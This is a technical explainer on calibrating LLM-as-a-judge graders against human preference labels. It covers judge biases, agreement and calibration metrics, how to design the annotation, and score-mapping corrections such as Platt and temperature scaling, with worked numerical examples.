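# Calibrating automated judges with human preference data and small learned reward models

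## What it means to calibrate an automated judge

An automated judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and must be repeated for every new version of the system being tested. The judge's prompt contains the task, the response and usually a rubric, which lists the grading criteria and describes what each grade means. The grade the judge returns, before any correction, is called the raw score.

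An automated judge's raw scores often differ from human ones, and much of the difference is systematic, meaning that the judge errs in the same direction on item after item. Calibration measures and removes this systematic error. People grade a modest sample of items that the judge has also graded (the anchor set), and the team fits a correction that brings the judge's output close to the human labels. In the simplest version, the judge is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers set by training) do not change, and the correction applies only to its output. The human label is a reference rather than the truth. Two careful raters often disagree, which limits how closely any correction can match their labels.

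### Rating one response, comparing two

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise from pairwise evaluation. A pointwise judge reads one response and scores it, say from 1 to 5. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow. Either kind can also use a reference answer, which helps in mathematics. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 first solved each problem and then judged the responses with its own solution in the prompt. Its failures on a small set of maths gradings fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

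The choice between ratings and pairwise comparisons depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Rating 20 responses takes 20 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 190. But nothing fixes what a rating of 4 means, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem, but it does not show how much better the winner is, and the order in which the responses are presented affects the result when it should not.

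### How judges' grades depart from human ones

Many judges are too generous. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open models grade 300 answers on a 100-point scale, and the models' scores averaged 23.04 and 9.54 points above the people's. The answers all came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the size of the error may be different for answers from other models. Repeating the grading did not help, because the two judges returned identical scores across three runs for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers. Judges that give pass-or-fail verdicts are also too generous. In *Beyond Consensus (2025)*, judges of feedback on faulty high-school programs recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid. In *OSReward (2026)*, where judges decided whether a software agent had completed a task on a computer,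 wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one for the strongest judges.

However, not all automated judges are generous. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* cites work in which they score essays lower than people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave the same Brazilian school essays to twelve judges and found that their average severity varied by 219 points on a 1000-point scale. The direction and size of the error depend on the judge and the task, so correcting a judge requires labels from the task it is used for.

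A judge may also use too little of its scale. Several studies reviewed in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters (2026)* found that model raters pulled scores towards the middle and avoided the extremes. Such a judge can get the average score right but still understate differences in quality, so that a real improvement of two points shows up as half a point.

In pairwise judging, the best-known fault is position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first (or second). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on pairs in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model was also almost perfectly repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating the question in the same order would not have revealed the bias.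 Capable judges do better but still show some position bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by rephrasing their lists and adding the rephrased items at the top. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answers 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Three years later, the evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges, though under a single rubric, while *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* still reports a padding effect of roughly 0.13 for its strongest judges. Both results can hold, because the first study tested ordinary pairs and the second tested deliberate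 padding. For calibration, what matters is how the judge's preference for length compares with people's, since people may like longer answers too.

The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output or style, is the most disputed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check and looked only at responses that fail them. In the worst case, on coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at about 20 times the rate for unrelated models. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference skewed model scores by up to 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), also on medical answers, reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

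Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a serious objection to earlier findings that judges prefer their own answers. A judge that fails a question is likely to be unsure about every answer to it, so its verdicts will sometimes favour its own answer for that reason alone. They replaced the judge's failed answer with another model's failed answer and tested whether the judge favoured its own more than the replacement. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared under blind evaluation once the experiment controlled for answer quality and judge severity, but appeared in another form when labels named the supposed author. Some self-preference looks real, but the raw rate at which a judge picks its own answers is a poor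 measure of it.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased? (2026)* lists other biases in automated judges, including sensitivity to emotional tone, fake references and rich formatting. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges (2026)* tested twelve biases and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several.

### How often judges and people agree

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures exclude ties; with ties included, they were 66% and 63% on the first turn. Agreement also rose with the difference in strength between the models being compared, from 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

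Later work has qualified the result, first by correcting for chance agreement. Two raters who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 85% agreement against a chance level of 50% gives (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. Norman and colleagues report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench for judges whose raw agreement was 79% to 85%. Their comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because their raw agreement excludes items that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. With the chance level of one third that they cite, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

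Chance correction also lowers the human standard. For MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette (2025)* reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, of 0.478 between people and 0.396 between people and GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 somewhat below the human level on that measure. *Judge's Verdict (2025)* compared 54 judges with the range of agreement found among people, and GPT-4 fell outside that range while GPT-4.1 fell inside. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cautions, citing the literature, that uncertain human labels can make a machine look human-level and that high agreement can hide differences in the scores themselves.

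### Order, scale and honest probabilities

The word "calibrated" can refer to three properties, and a judge can have one without another. Its ordering is right when it gives higher scores to the responses that people rate higher. Its scale is right when a 7 from the judge means the same as a 7 from a person. Its probabilities are accurate when people prefer the first response in about 70% of the comparisons where the judge gives that response a 70% chance of being preferred. Statisticians usually mean this third property, and "probability calibration" is the unambiguous name for it.

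Five responses, on a scale from 1 to 10, are enough to separate order from scale.

| Response | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| W | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| X | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | 9 | 10 | 7 |

Judge A ranks the responses perfectly, but its scores are lenient and compressed. A team using it to pick the best response would correctly choose Z, but with a pass mark of 6 it would pass all five responses, where people pass two. Doubling each score and subtracting 11 easily fixes this. Judge B uses the same five scores as people but swaps neighbouring responses, and no correction that keeps higher scores higher can fix that.

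Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the judge's score and the human score. Judge A's is (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 3, and judge B's is (2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.6. Averaging the differences with their plus and minus signs gives the signed bias, which is +3 for A and 0 for B. A judge that gave every response a 5 would have a mean absolute error of (4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 5 = 2.4, lower than judge A's, even though its scores couldn't distinguish better responses from worse ones.

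Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. When there are no ties, Spearman's rho equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Every d is 0 for judge A, so rho is 1. For judge B, rho is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 10 / 10 = 1 for judge A and (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 for judge B.

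Earth mover's distance compares the distribution of the judge's scores with that of the human scores, ignoring which item got which score. When both lists have the same number of scores, it is the average gap between them after sorting each list and pairing the scores in order. Judge A's distance is (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 3. Judge B's is 0, because its sorted scores match the human ones. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, report it alongside mean absolute error to expose corrections that achieve a low error by pulling every prediction towards the average.

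Real judges often resemble judge A more than published correlations suggest. Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges all had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, which did not reflect the 219-point spread in their severity. Corrections mostly act on the scale. When Subasic and colleagues fitted a wide range of corrections to frozen judges on five datasets, the best cut the median absolute error by about a third, but the median rank correlation stayed at 0.494 for Spearman and 0.450 for Kendall. A correction that only stretches or shifts the scale cannot change rank correlation, because it leaves the scores in the same order.

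The Brier score measures how well a judge's probabilities match people's choices. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the probability the judge assigned to a response and y is 1 if people chose that response and 0 if not. Lower is better. Suppose a judge assigns 90% to its favourite in each of five comparisons, and people agree in three. The score is (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 5 = 0.33. If the judge had assigned 60% each time, the score would have been (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.24. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest in expectation when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so a judge can't improve its score on average by being overconfident.

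Expected calibration error groups predictions with similar probabilities into bins. It takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the bin. If all five predictions are stated at 90%, they share a bin and the error is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3. If they are stated at 60%, the error is 0. A judge with no skill would also score 0 if it assigned the overall rate to every comparison, so the Brier score should be reported as well. Norman and colleagues left out both measures because most providers of hosted models do not expose the probabilities behind a verdict. In such cases, a calibrated probability has to come from the fitted correction.

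### From preferences to scores

People who compare responses leave behind choices, not numbers, and turning choices into scores takes a model of how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score s and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer A to B 50% of the time. The prediction rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. Leads add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Actual preferences can break this rule, for instance when people weigh different qualities in different pairs.

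A reward model extends the scores to responses that nobody has compared. In the common design that Son and colleagues describe, a language model gets an extra output layer, or head, that returns a continuous score instead of text. For each pair, the model scores the response that the person chose and the one they rejected, and the formula converts the difference into p, the probability of the person's choice. The loss is −log p. If the chosen response is ahead by 1, p is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; if it is behind by 1, p is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters to widen the chosen response's lead. The push is proportional to 1 − p, so it is strongest for pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

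This loss is also a proper scoring rule, so minimizing it favors accurate probabilities as well as the right order. It doesn't set the zero of the scale, because adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and so the predictions, unchanged. A team that wants a reward score to read like a grade from 1 to 5 also needs some human ratings. A calibration head fitted to preferences is a small reward model of this kind. Its inputs are a few features of the judge's output, such as the raw score and the length of the response, rather than the whole text.

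### The order of the work and the price of a correction

To calibrate a judge, a team draws items from the task it cares about, has people rate or compare them, and runs the judge on the same items. It then chooses a form of correction that suits the judge's errors and the number of labels, fits it on part of this labelled anchor set, and tests it on the rest; Subasic and colleagues held back 30% for this. If the test goes well, the team applies the correction to unlabelled items until the task, the rubric or the judge changes. Judges that run on hosted models change often. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found that severity shifted in all five, by as much as 133 points in 1000. A correction fitted before such a shift needs refitting.

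The simplest remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same response wins twice, which requires no labels. The next simplest is a score map, a function of the raw score alone. It takes milliseconds to fit on a laptop and can correct the scale of the scores but not their order. A statistical model with terms for position, length and other known biases needs slightly more resources and can change the order where those biases distorted it. A calibration head uses more of the judge's output and needs more labels to avoid fitting noise. A reward model that reads the full text needs still more resources, usually a large set of preferences and hardware to train on.

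Adapting the judge itself is more demanding still because it requires access to the judge's weights, even if only a small share of them changes. Fully retraining the judge is the most demanding option, and Subasic and colleagues point out that each new rubric, subject area or underlying model requires another training run.

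## Collecting the human judgments

Every correction, from a score map to a retrained judge, is fitted to human labels and reproduces their flaws. Most choices about labels have to be made before rating starts, because later analysis can't recover information that wasn't recorded.

### Whose judgment counts

A team that wants its judge to match "human intent" first has to say which humans it means. A medical chatbot's answers could be judged by the standards of doctors, patients, or the people who wrote the company's safety policy, and these groups may grade the same answer differently.

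Crowd workers and experts can rate the same text very differently. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles and had five crowd workers and three experts rate every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Both groups had the same instructions, yet the correlation between their average scores was close to 0. For one summary that repeated the word "camera" three times in a row, the experts gave 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave 2.8 and 3.2, apparently treating a language fault as a factual one. A judge calibrated to either group would look useless when tested against the other. Part of the gap may come from faulty data, since *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports that the five crowd ratings are identical copies in 807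 of the 1,600 released records.

*Judge's Verdict* used three experts per item, and its ethics statement cautions that their judgments may reflect the culture and language of a North American pool. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out one rater at a time and checking whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the rest. A judge can pass this test simply because the raters were weak or careless, so the paper asks researchers to report how well the raters agreed and who they were.

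### The same instructions for people and judge

Human raters should use the same rubric as the judge. The raters in *Tiny Moves* (2026) received the judge's exact prompt and did not see each other's labels or the judge's. The expert in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used the codebook that the judge's prompts came from.

Suppose the prompt tells the judge to take off two points for a missing source, but the human guideline doesn't mention sources. The judge will score unsourced answers about two points lower than people do, and the correction will treat that gap as judge bias. Testing on held-out labels won't reveal the mistake, because those labels came from the same guideline. If someone later removes the rule from the prompt, the old correction will still add points to make up for a deduction the judge no longer makes.

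The information and tools given to raters also affect how useful their labels are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three labelling procedures by the quality of the reward model trained on the labels. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. Telling raters what kind of task it was and what a good response needed raised it to 72.1. The full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and code, raised it to 74.2.

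### Ratings, preferences and ties

The labels should suit the decision the judge will support. Setting a pass mark requires ratings, while choosing between two versions of a system requires only preferences. Liu and colleagues used preferences because they could not hold their human and model labellers to one rating standard, although they note that scoring responses individually has worked better elsewhere.

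The length of a rating scale seems to matter less. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared 5-point and 10-point scales for four summarisation models on two news datasets. The same model had the highest average score on both scales and both datasets, and only models with similar scores in the middle of the ranking changed places. The study measured the reliability of rankings and of individual scores separately, because labels good enough to rank models may still be too noisy to correct individual scores.

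Preference forms should offer a neutral option. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators chose the neutral option in 43.9% of comparisons for harmlessness and 31.1% for helpfulness. Without it, they would have had to pick a side in those comparisons, perhaps at random. A neutral choice can enter the Bradley–Terry loss as half a win for each response.

### Which items to label

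The safest anchor set is a random sample of the responses that the judge will grade. Calibrating on a convenience sample can make the judge less accurate. Suppose the judge scores weak responses 2 points too high and strong ones correctly. If half the anchor set is weak, the judge's average error on that set is +1, so the correction subtracts 1 point from every score. If only 10% of the responses it will grade are weak, its average error on those responses is +0.2 before the correction, and subtracting 1 point makes its scores 0.8 points too low on average.

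A small random sample may include too few examples of rare labels. About 85% of the expert ratings for consistency and fluency in SummEval are 5s, so a small random sample would contain few lower ratings. A stratified sample takes a set number of items from each group. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) stratified its sample of 152 items by model and by whether the model had given in to the user, which ensured examples of both outcomes. Estimates of averages must then weight each response by its group's real share divided by that group's share of the sample. In the example above, weak responses would get a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and strong ones 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which brings the estimated bias back to 0.2.

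A tight budget may also force a choice between checking each answer fully and covering more topics. Answers in the TREC 2024 RAG Track, a shared evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) explains that the organisers had people check only the first citation in each sentence to cover more topics. The human judgments therefore provide no information about later citations.

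### Five hundred annotations, spent two ways

A team with money for 500 annotations could have one person rate each of 500 items, or five people rate each of 100. Suppose the judge's error, measured against the average score of a very large panel, has a standard deviation of 1 point across items, and a single rater's deviation from the panel average also has a standard deviation of 1 point. With N items and K raters per item, the standard error of the judge's average bias is √((1 + 1/K) / N).

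| | 500 items, one rater | 100 items, five raters | 300 items with one rater, 40 with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average bias | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.074 |
| Standard error of one item's human score | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 or 0.45 |
| Items for fitting a correction | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| Items that show rater disagreement | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The second design would need 300 items and 1,500 annotations to estimate bias as precisely as the first. Labeling more items also helps when the correction varies along the scale or between kinds of response. But with only one label per item, nobody can tell whether the judge or the rater is unusual when they differ by 2 points. The mixed design in the last column estimates bias slightly less precisely, weighting items by their reliability, but it also measures rater noise, so it is a sensible default.

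Studies differ on whether to spread a fixed rating budget across many items or concentrate it on fewer. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated budgets on three sets of emotion labels and found that spreading them across items beat concentrating them in all 15 cases, 14 of them significantly. On one set, the first extra label on an item cut the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters on one dataset rose from 40 to 100 once its simulation tracked the same people across items.

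These studies had different aims. The result of a significance test on a subjective task has to replicate with new raters, while a calibration team mostly wants to know how the judge's error varies across items. The team should therefore usually favor more items over more labels per item, with enough repeated labels to measure the noise.

The total budget also depends on the method. The approaches that Lyu and colleagues compared used from 30 to nearly 18,000 labelled items. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the share of items worth sending to a person when the judge's scores on unlabelled items also enter the final estimate. That share depends on the relative price of human and judge labels, and on the judge's mean squared error compared with the variance of the human labels.

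### What disagreement tells

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct given a short context, definitely incorrect, or neither. Two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, had five labels per test item and treated the majority label as correct. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) selected items on which only three of the five labels had agreed and collected 100 new labels for each, creating ChaosNLI. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These were the most contested items, so the changes amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

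Two of the items show different kinds of disagreement. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original labels were 3 to 2 for "correct", but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither", so the first panel was too small. In the other, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is "falling to safety". The new raters split 50 to 50, and a larger panel would probably not settle the disagreement.

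Low agreement doesn't prove that raters were careless when they can legitimately disagree, so Nie and colleagues tested them on separate items that had produced near-unanimous answers. About 40% of applicants failed an opening test. For those who passed, one item in ten was a hidden check, and raters whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% could not continue.

Discussion between raters can also hide disagreement. In SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.413 for the experts' first round and 0.492 for the crowd. The experts then rechecked scores that differed by more than 2 points, while able to see their colleagues' scores, and alpha rose to 0.713. Some of the rise must come from corrected mistakes, but Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could also pull scores towards the first-round average. The revised scores may be the better reference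 for a judge, but the first-round alpha of 0.413 better measures how closely independent experts agree.

A majority label is enough when nearly everyone agrees, or when the question has a checkable answer and the dissenters made mistakes. Teams should keep the full distribution of votes when the question depends on taste or values, or when the judge has to state probabilities. If 60% of people prefer response A, the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Recording only "A won" makes the fitted lead keep growing, as if everyone had preferred A.

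Five raters can usually identify the majority preference but give only a rough estimate of the split. If 70% of people prefer A, a panel of five will favour A 84% of the time, but its estimate of that percentage will have a standard error of 20 points. A model can still learn from many such panels together, which is why Lyu and colleagues train on individual ratings. This requires datasets to keep the raw labels. In one round of DynaSent, a sentiment dataset, the released development and test files contain only sentences on which at least four of five people agreed, so Lyu and colleagues had to build new splits from the training file.

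### The ceiling on agreement

Rater noise limits how well even a perfect judge can correlate with human scores. Suppose the true quality of the items has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so does the noise in one rater's scores. Two raters' scores will then correlate at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A judge that always gave the average score of a large panel would correlate with a single rater at √0.5 = 0.71, and with the average of five raters at √(1 / 1.2) = 0.91. A measured correlation of 0.65 is therefore close to the limit when the judge is compared with one rater, but well below it when the judge is compared with the average of five.

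A judge with less noise than a single rater can agree with people more than they agree with each other, which may be part of the reason GPT-4 did so on MT-Bench. The agreement between two people is therefore not an upper limit on how well a judge can agree with people.

ChaosNLI directly estimates the ceiling. New annotators gave another 100 labels per item for 200 SNLI items and 200 MNLI items. Their majority label matched the majority of the first 100 labels on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, but matched the original five-label majority on only 77.5% and 66%. A judge that reproduced the majority opinion of 100 people would therefore be marked wrong on about a third of these MNLI items if it were scored against the original labels.

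The limit varies a lot between tasks. Raters in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether a response broke a stated rule, and kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge. *Beyond Social Pressure* asked a harder question, whether a model had given in to the user. Kappa there was 0.395 between people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge, on only 30 shared items.

However, similar kappas don't prove that the judge is as good as a person. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used a judge to classify what happened to a model's claim after the user objected, with four possible categories. The kappa was 0.52 between judge and human, and 0.54 between humans. But on the items where both people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, which rater noise can hardly explain. When the categories were merged into "kept" and "dropped", it matched them 85.2%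 of the time.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on about 25% of items. On those items, the judge's agreement with the raters was 0.93 for a yes-or-no question but only 0.63 on a graded scale. Reporting results separately for unanimous items is a simple way to distinguish a judge's errors from noise in the raters' judgments.

### Modelling individual raters

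Raters also have stable habits. Ten annotators in the PersonaJudge study worked on both tasks, and how often they chose "neutral" on one correlated at 0.728 with how often they chose it on the other. If one rater labels all of model A's responses and another labels all of model B's, such habits will look like a difference between the models. Assigning responses to raters at random and recording a rater ID with every label help guard against this.

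PersonaJudge tries to predict each person's verdicts. The prompt contains up to eight of that person's earlier judgments, sometimes with a transcript of their reasons or a log of their clicks. The model first predicts whether the person will have a preference and, if so, which response they will prefer. In tests on 60 held-out judgments per person and task, the recommended setting raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Averaged over all settings, the gains were only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. Including reasons helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as click logs. Including click logs often made predictions worse.

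On average, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts a person's most frequent label. When people disagreed with the majority, it predicted their exact label about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three labels. The technique may help researchers study how raters differ, but simulated raters are a poor substitute for real ones.

### Labels from people and models together

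In Skywork-Reward-V2, people checked a "gold" set of preference pairs, using outside tools but making the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, on which Liu and colleagues trained a reward model. They then tested the model on the gold pairs and searched a pool of unverified pairs for similar ones, retrieving eight for each gold pair it got wrong and three for each it got right with a probability of 0.7. The language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and an automatic second stage extended the dataset to 26 million.

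Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of this procedure separately in the first round. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1, which may be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above the result from their unaided labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weak result for models alone may partly reflect the particular models used. Searching for errors works well for choosing training pairs, but it gives a poor estimate of average error because it selects hard cases.

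Showing that a judge matches people requires labels from people, and labels from a stronger model cannot replace them, however good the model is. Suppose people give a set of responses an average score of 3.0, a strong model gives them 3.8, and the judge being calibrated gives them 4.0. A correction fitted to the strong model's labels removes 0.2 of the judge's error and leaves 0.8. A test on more of those labels would show no remaining bias, and collecting ten thousand of them would only estimate the wrong average more precisely. Strong models can still help by finding unusual items or drafting a rubric.

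### Keeping related items together

Randomly splitting the anchor set into fitting and test items is risky when items share a source. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, so if a random 60% of summaries go to the fitting set, almost every test summary will share its article with summaries in that set. A flexible correction can then learn which articles get low scores, and seem to predict human judgment when it is only using the article's identity.

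A grouped split fixes this by putting everything from one source on the same side of the split. Lyu and colleagues split SummEval by article, the dialogue dataset Topical-Chat by conversation, and other datasets by prompt or instruction. They also removed every context that appears in ChaosNLI from their fitting data. In pairwise data, both orders of a pair belong on the same side, as do all pairs that share a prompt.

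Grouping also shows how little independent evidence a test set may hold. The 320 SummEval summaries in the test set come from 20 articles, and the 72 Topical-Chat responses come from 12 conversations. Confidence intervals should reflect the number of sources, so Lyu and colleagues resample whole groups instead of single items.

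## Correcting the judge's score with a one-variable map

Once a team has labels, the cheapest correction is a score map g, which turns a raw score j into a corrected score g(j). For a judge that grades from 1 to 5, a score map is only five numbers, one for each grade. Some methods choose the numbers that best predict the human score of each response. Others choose numbers that make the corrected scores, taken together, look like the human scores. The two aims can conflict, as a small example shows. A judge and a person have each graded ten responses, with these results (the judge's score comes first):

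(2,1) (2,2) (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4) (5,3) (5,4)

The judge's scores average 3.5 and the person's average 2.5. The mean absolute error is 1.0. The earth mover's distance is also 1.0, because each of the judge's sorted scores is one point above the human score of the same rank.

### Shifting and rescaling

The simplest map subtracts the judge's average bias, so here g(j) = j − 1. This is enough if the judge overrates weak and strong responses by the same amount. If the judge also stretches or compresses the scale, the map needs a slope, so g(j) = a + bj.

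Teams usually set the slope by matching or by least squares. Matching gives the corrected scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores, so b is the human standard deviation divided by the judge's. Least squares minimises the squared error on individual responses, so b is the matching slope times r, the correlation between judge and human scores. In both cases, a is the human mean minus b times the judge's mean. Since r is almost always below 1, least squares gives a flatter line. In the example, the two standard deviations are equal and r is 0.71, so matching gives j − 1 and least squares gives 0.71j.

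The flatter line is sensible for predicting how a person would score one response, because a noisy judge's highest scores are partly luck. But it also narrows the spread of the scores, which makes it misleading for estimating how many responses people would rate highly.

Exam boards face the same problem when two versions of a test differ in difficulty. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of an old version with a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 9, and a new one with a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 10. Matching the means and standard deviations converts new scores with 0.9 × score + 2.7. This lowers a strong student's 87 by 6 points, to 81, and a weaker student's 67 by 4 points, to 63.

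*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested such maps on judges that rated the success of recorded conversations. The table gives the average earth mover's distance between corrected and human scores on conversations outside a randomly chosen anchor set.

| Map | 8 anchors | 32 anchors | 128 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
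| Least-squares line | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Matching the mean and standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Line that minimises the distance itself | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Matching the lowest and highest scores | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Least squares did worse than no correction. These judges correlated weakly with people, so it would have greatly narrowed the spread of their scores. Matching the extremes did worst, since two unusual conversations can determine the whole map. Züfle and colleagues recommend matching the mean and standard deviation with about 32 anchors. They also searched 1,000 candidate anchor sets for one that worked well with other judges, which cut the distance for matching with eight anchors from 0.64 to 0.49.

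### Platt and temperature scaling

A team that needs probabilities, for example the chance that a response would pass human review, can use Platt scaling. It fits the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model to the judge's score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aj + b))).

We fit a and b by minimising the same log loss used to train a reward model. Suppose a response passes when the person gives it at least 3. In the ten pairs, the person passed neither of the two responses the judge graded 2, one of the three graded 3, two of the three graded 4, and both graded 5. The fit gives aj + b = 2.14(j − 3.5), so the pass probabilities for judge grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 4%, 26%, 74% and 96%.

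Platt scaling assumes that each extra point from the judge adds the same amount to the log-odds of passing, ln(q / (1 − q)). It has only two parameters, so it needs few labels. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases on eight classification problems. With fewer than about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling beat isotonic regression, the more flexible method described below.

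Very small sets are still risky. If every passing response has a higher judge score than every failing one, the best-fitting curve becomes a vertical step and all probabilities go to 0 or 1. To prevent this, Platt replaced the target of 1 for a pass with (passes + 1) / (passes + 2), and the target of 0 for a failure with 1 / (failures + 2). With five passes and five failures, the targets become 0.86 and 0.14.

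Some judges output a probability p. Temperature scaling converts it to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides z by a single number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a probability of 95% gives z = 2.94, and a temperature of 3 reduces the probability to 73%. This can work well for classifiers that are accurate but overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its predicted classes.

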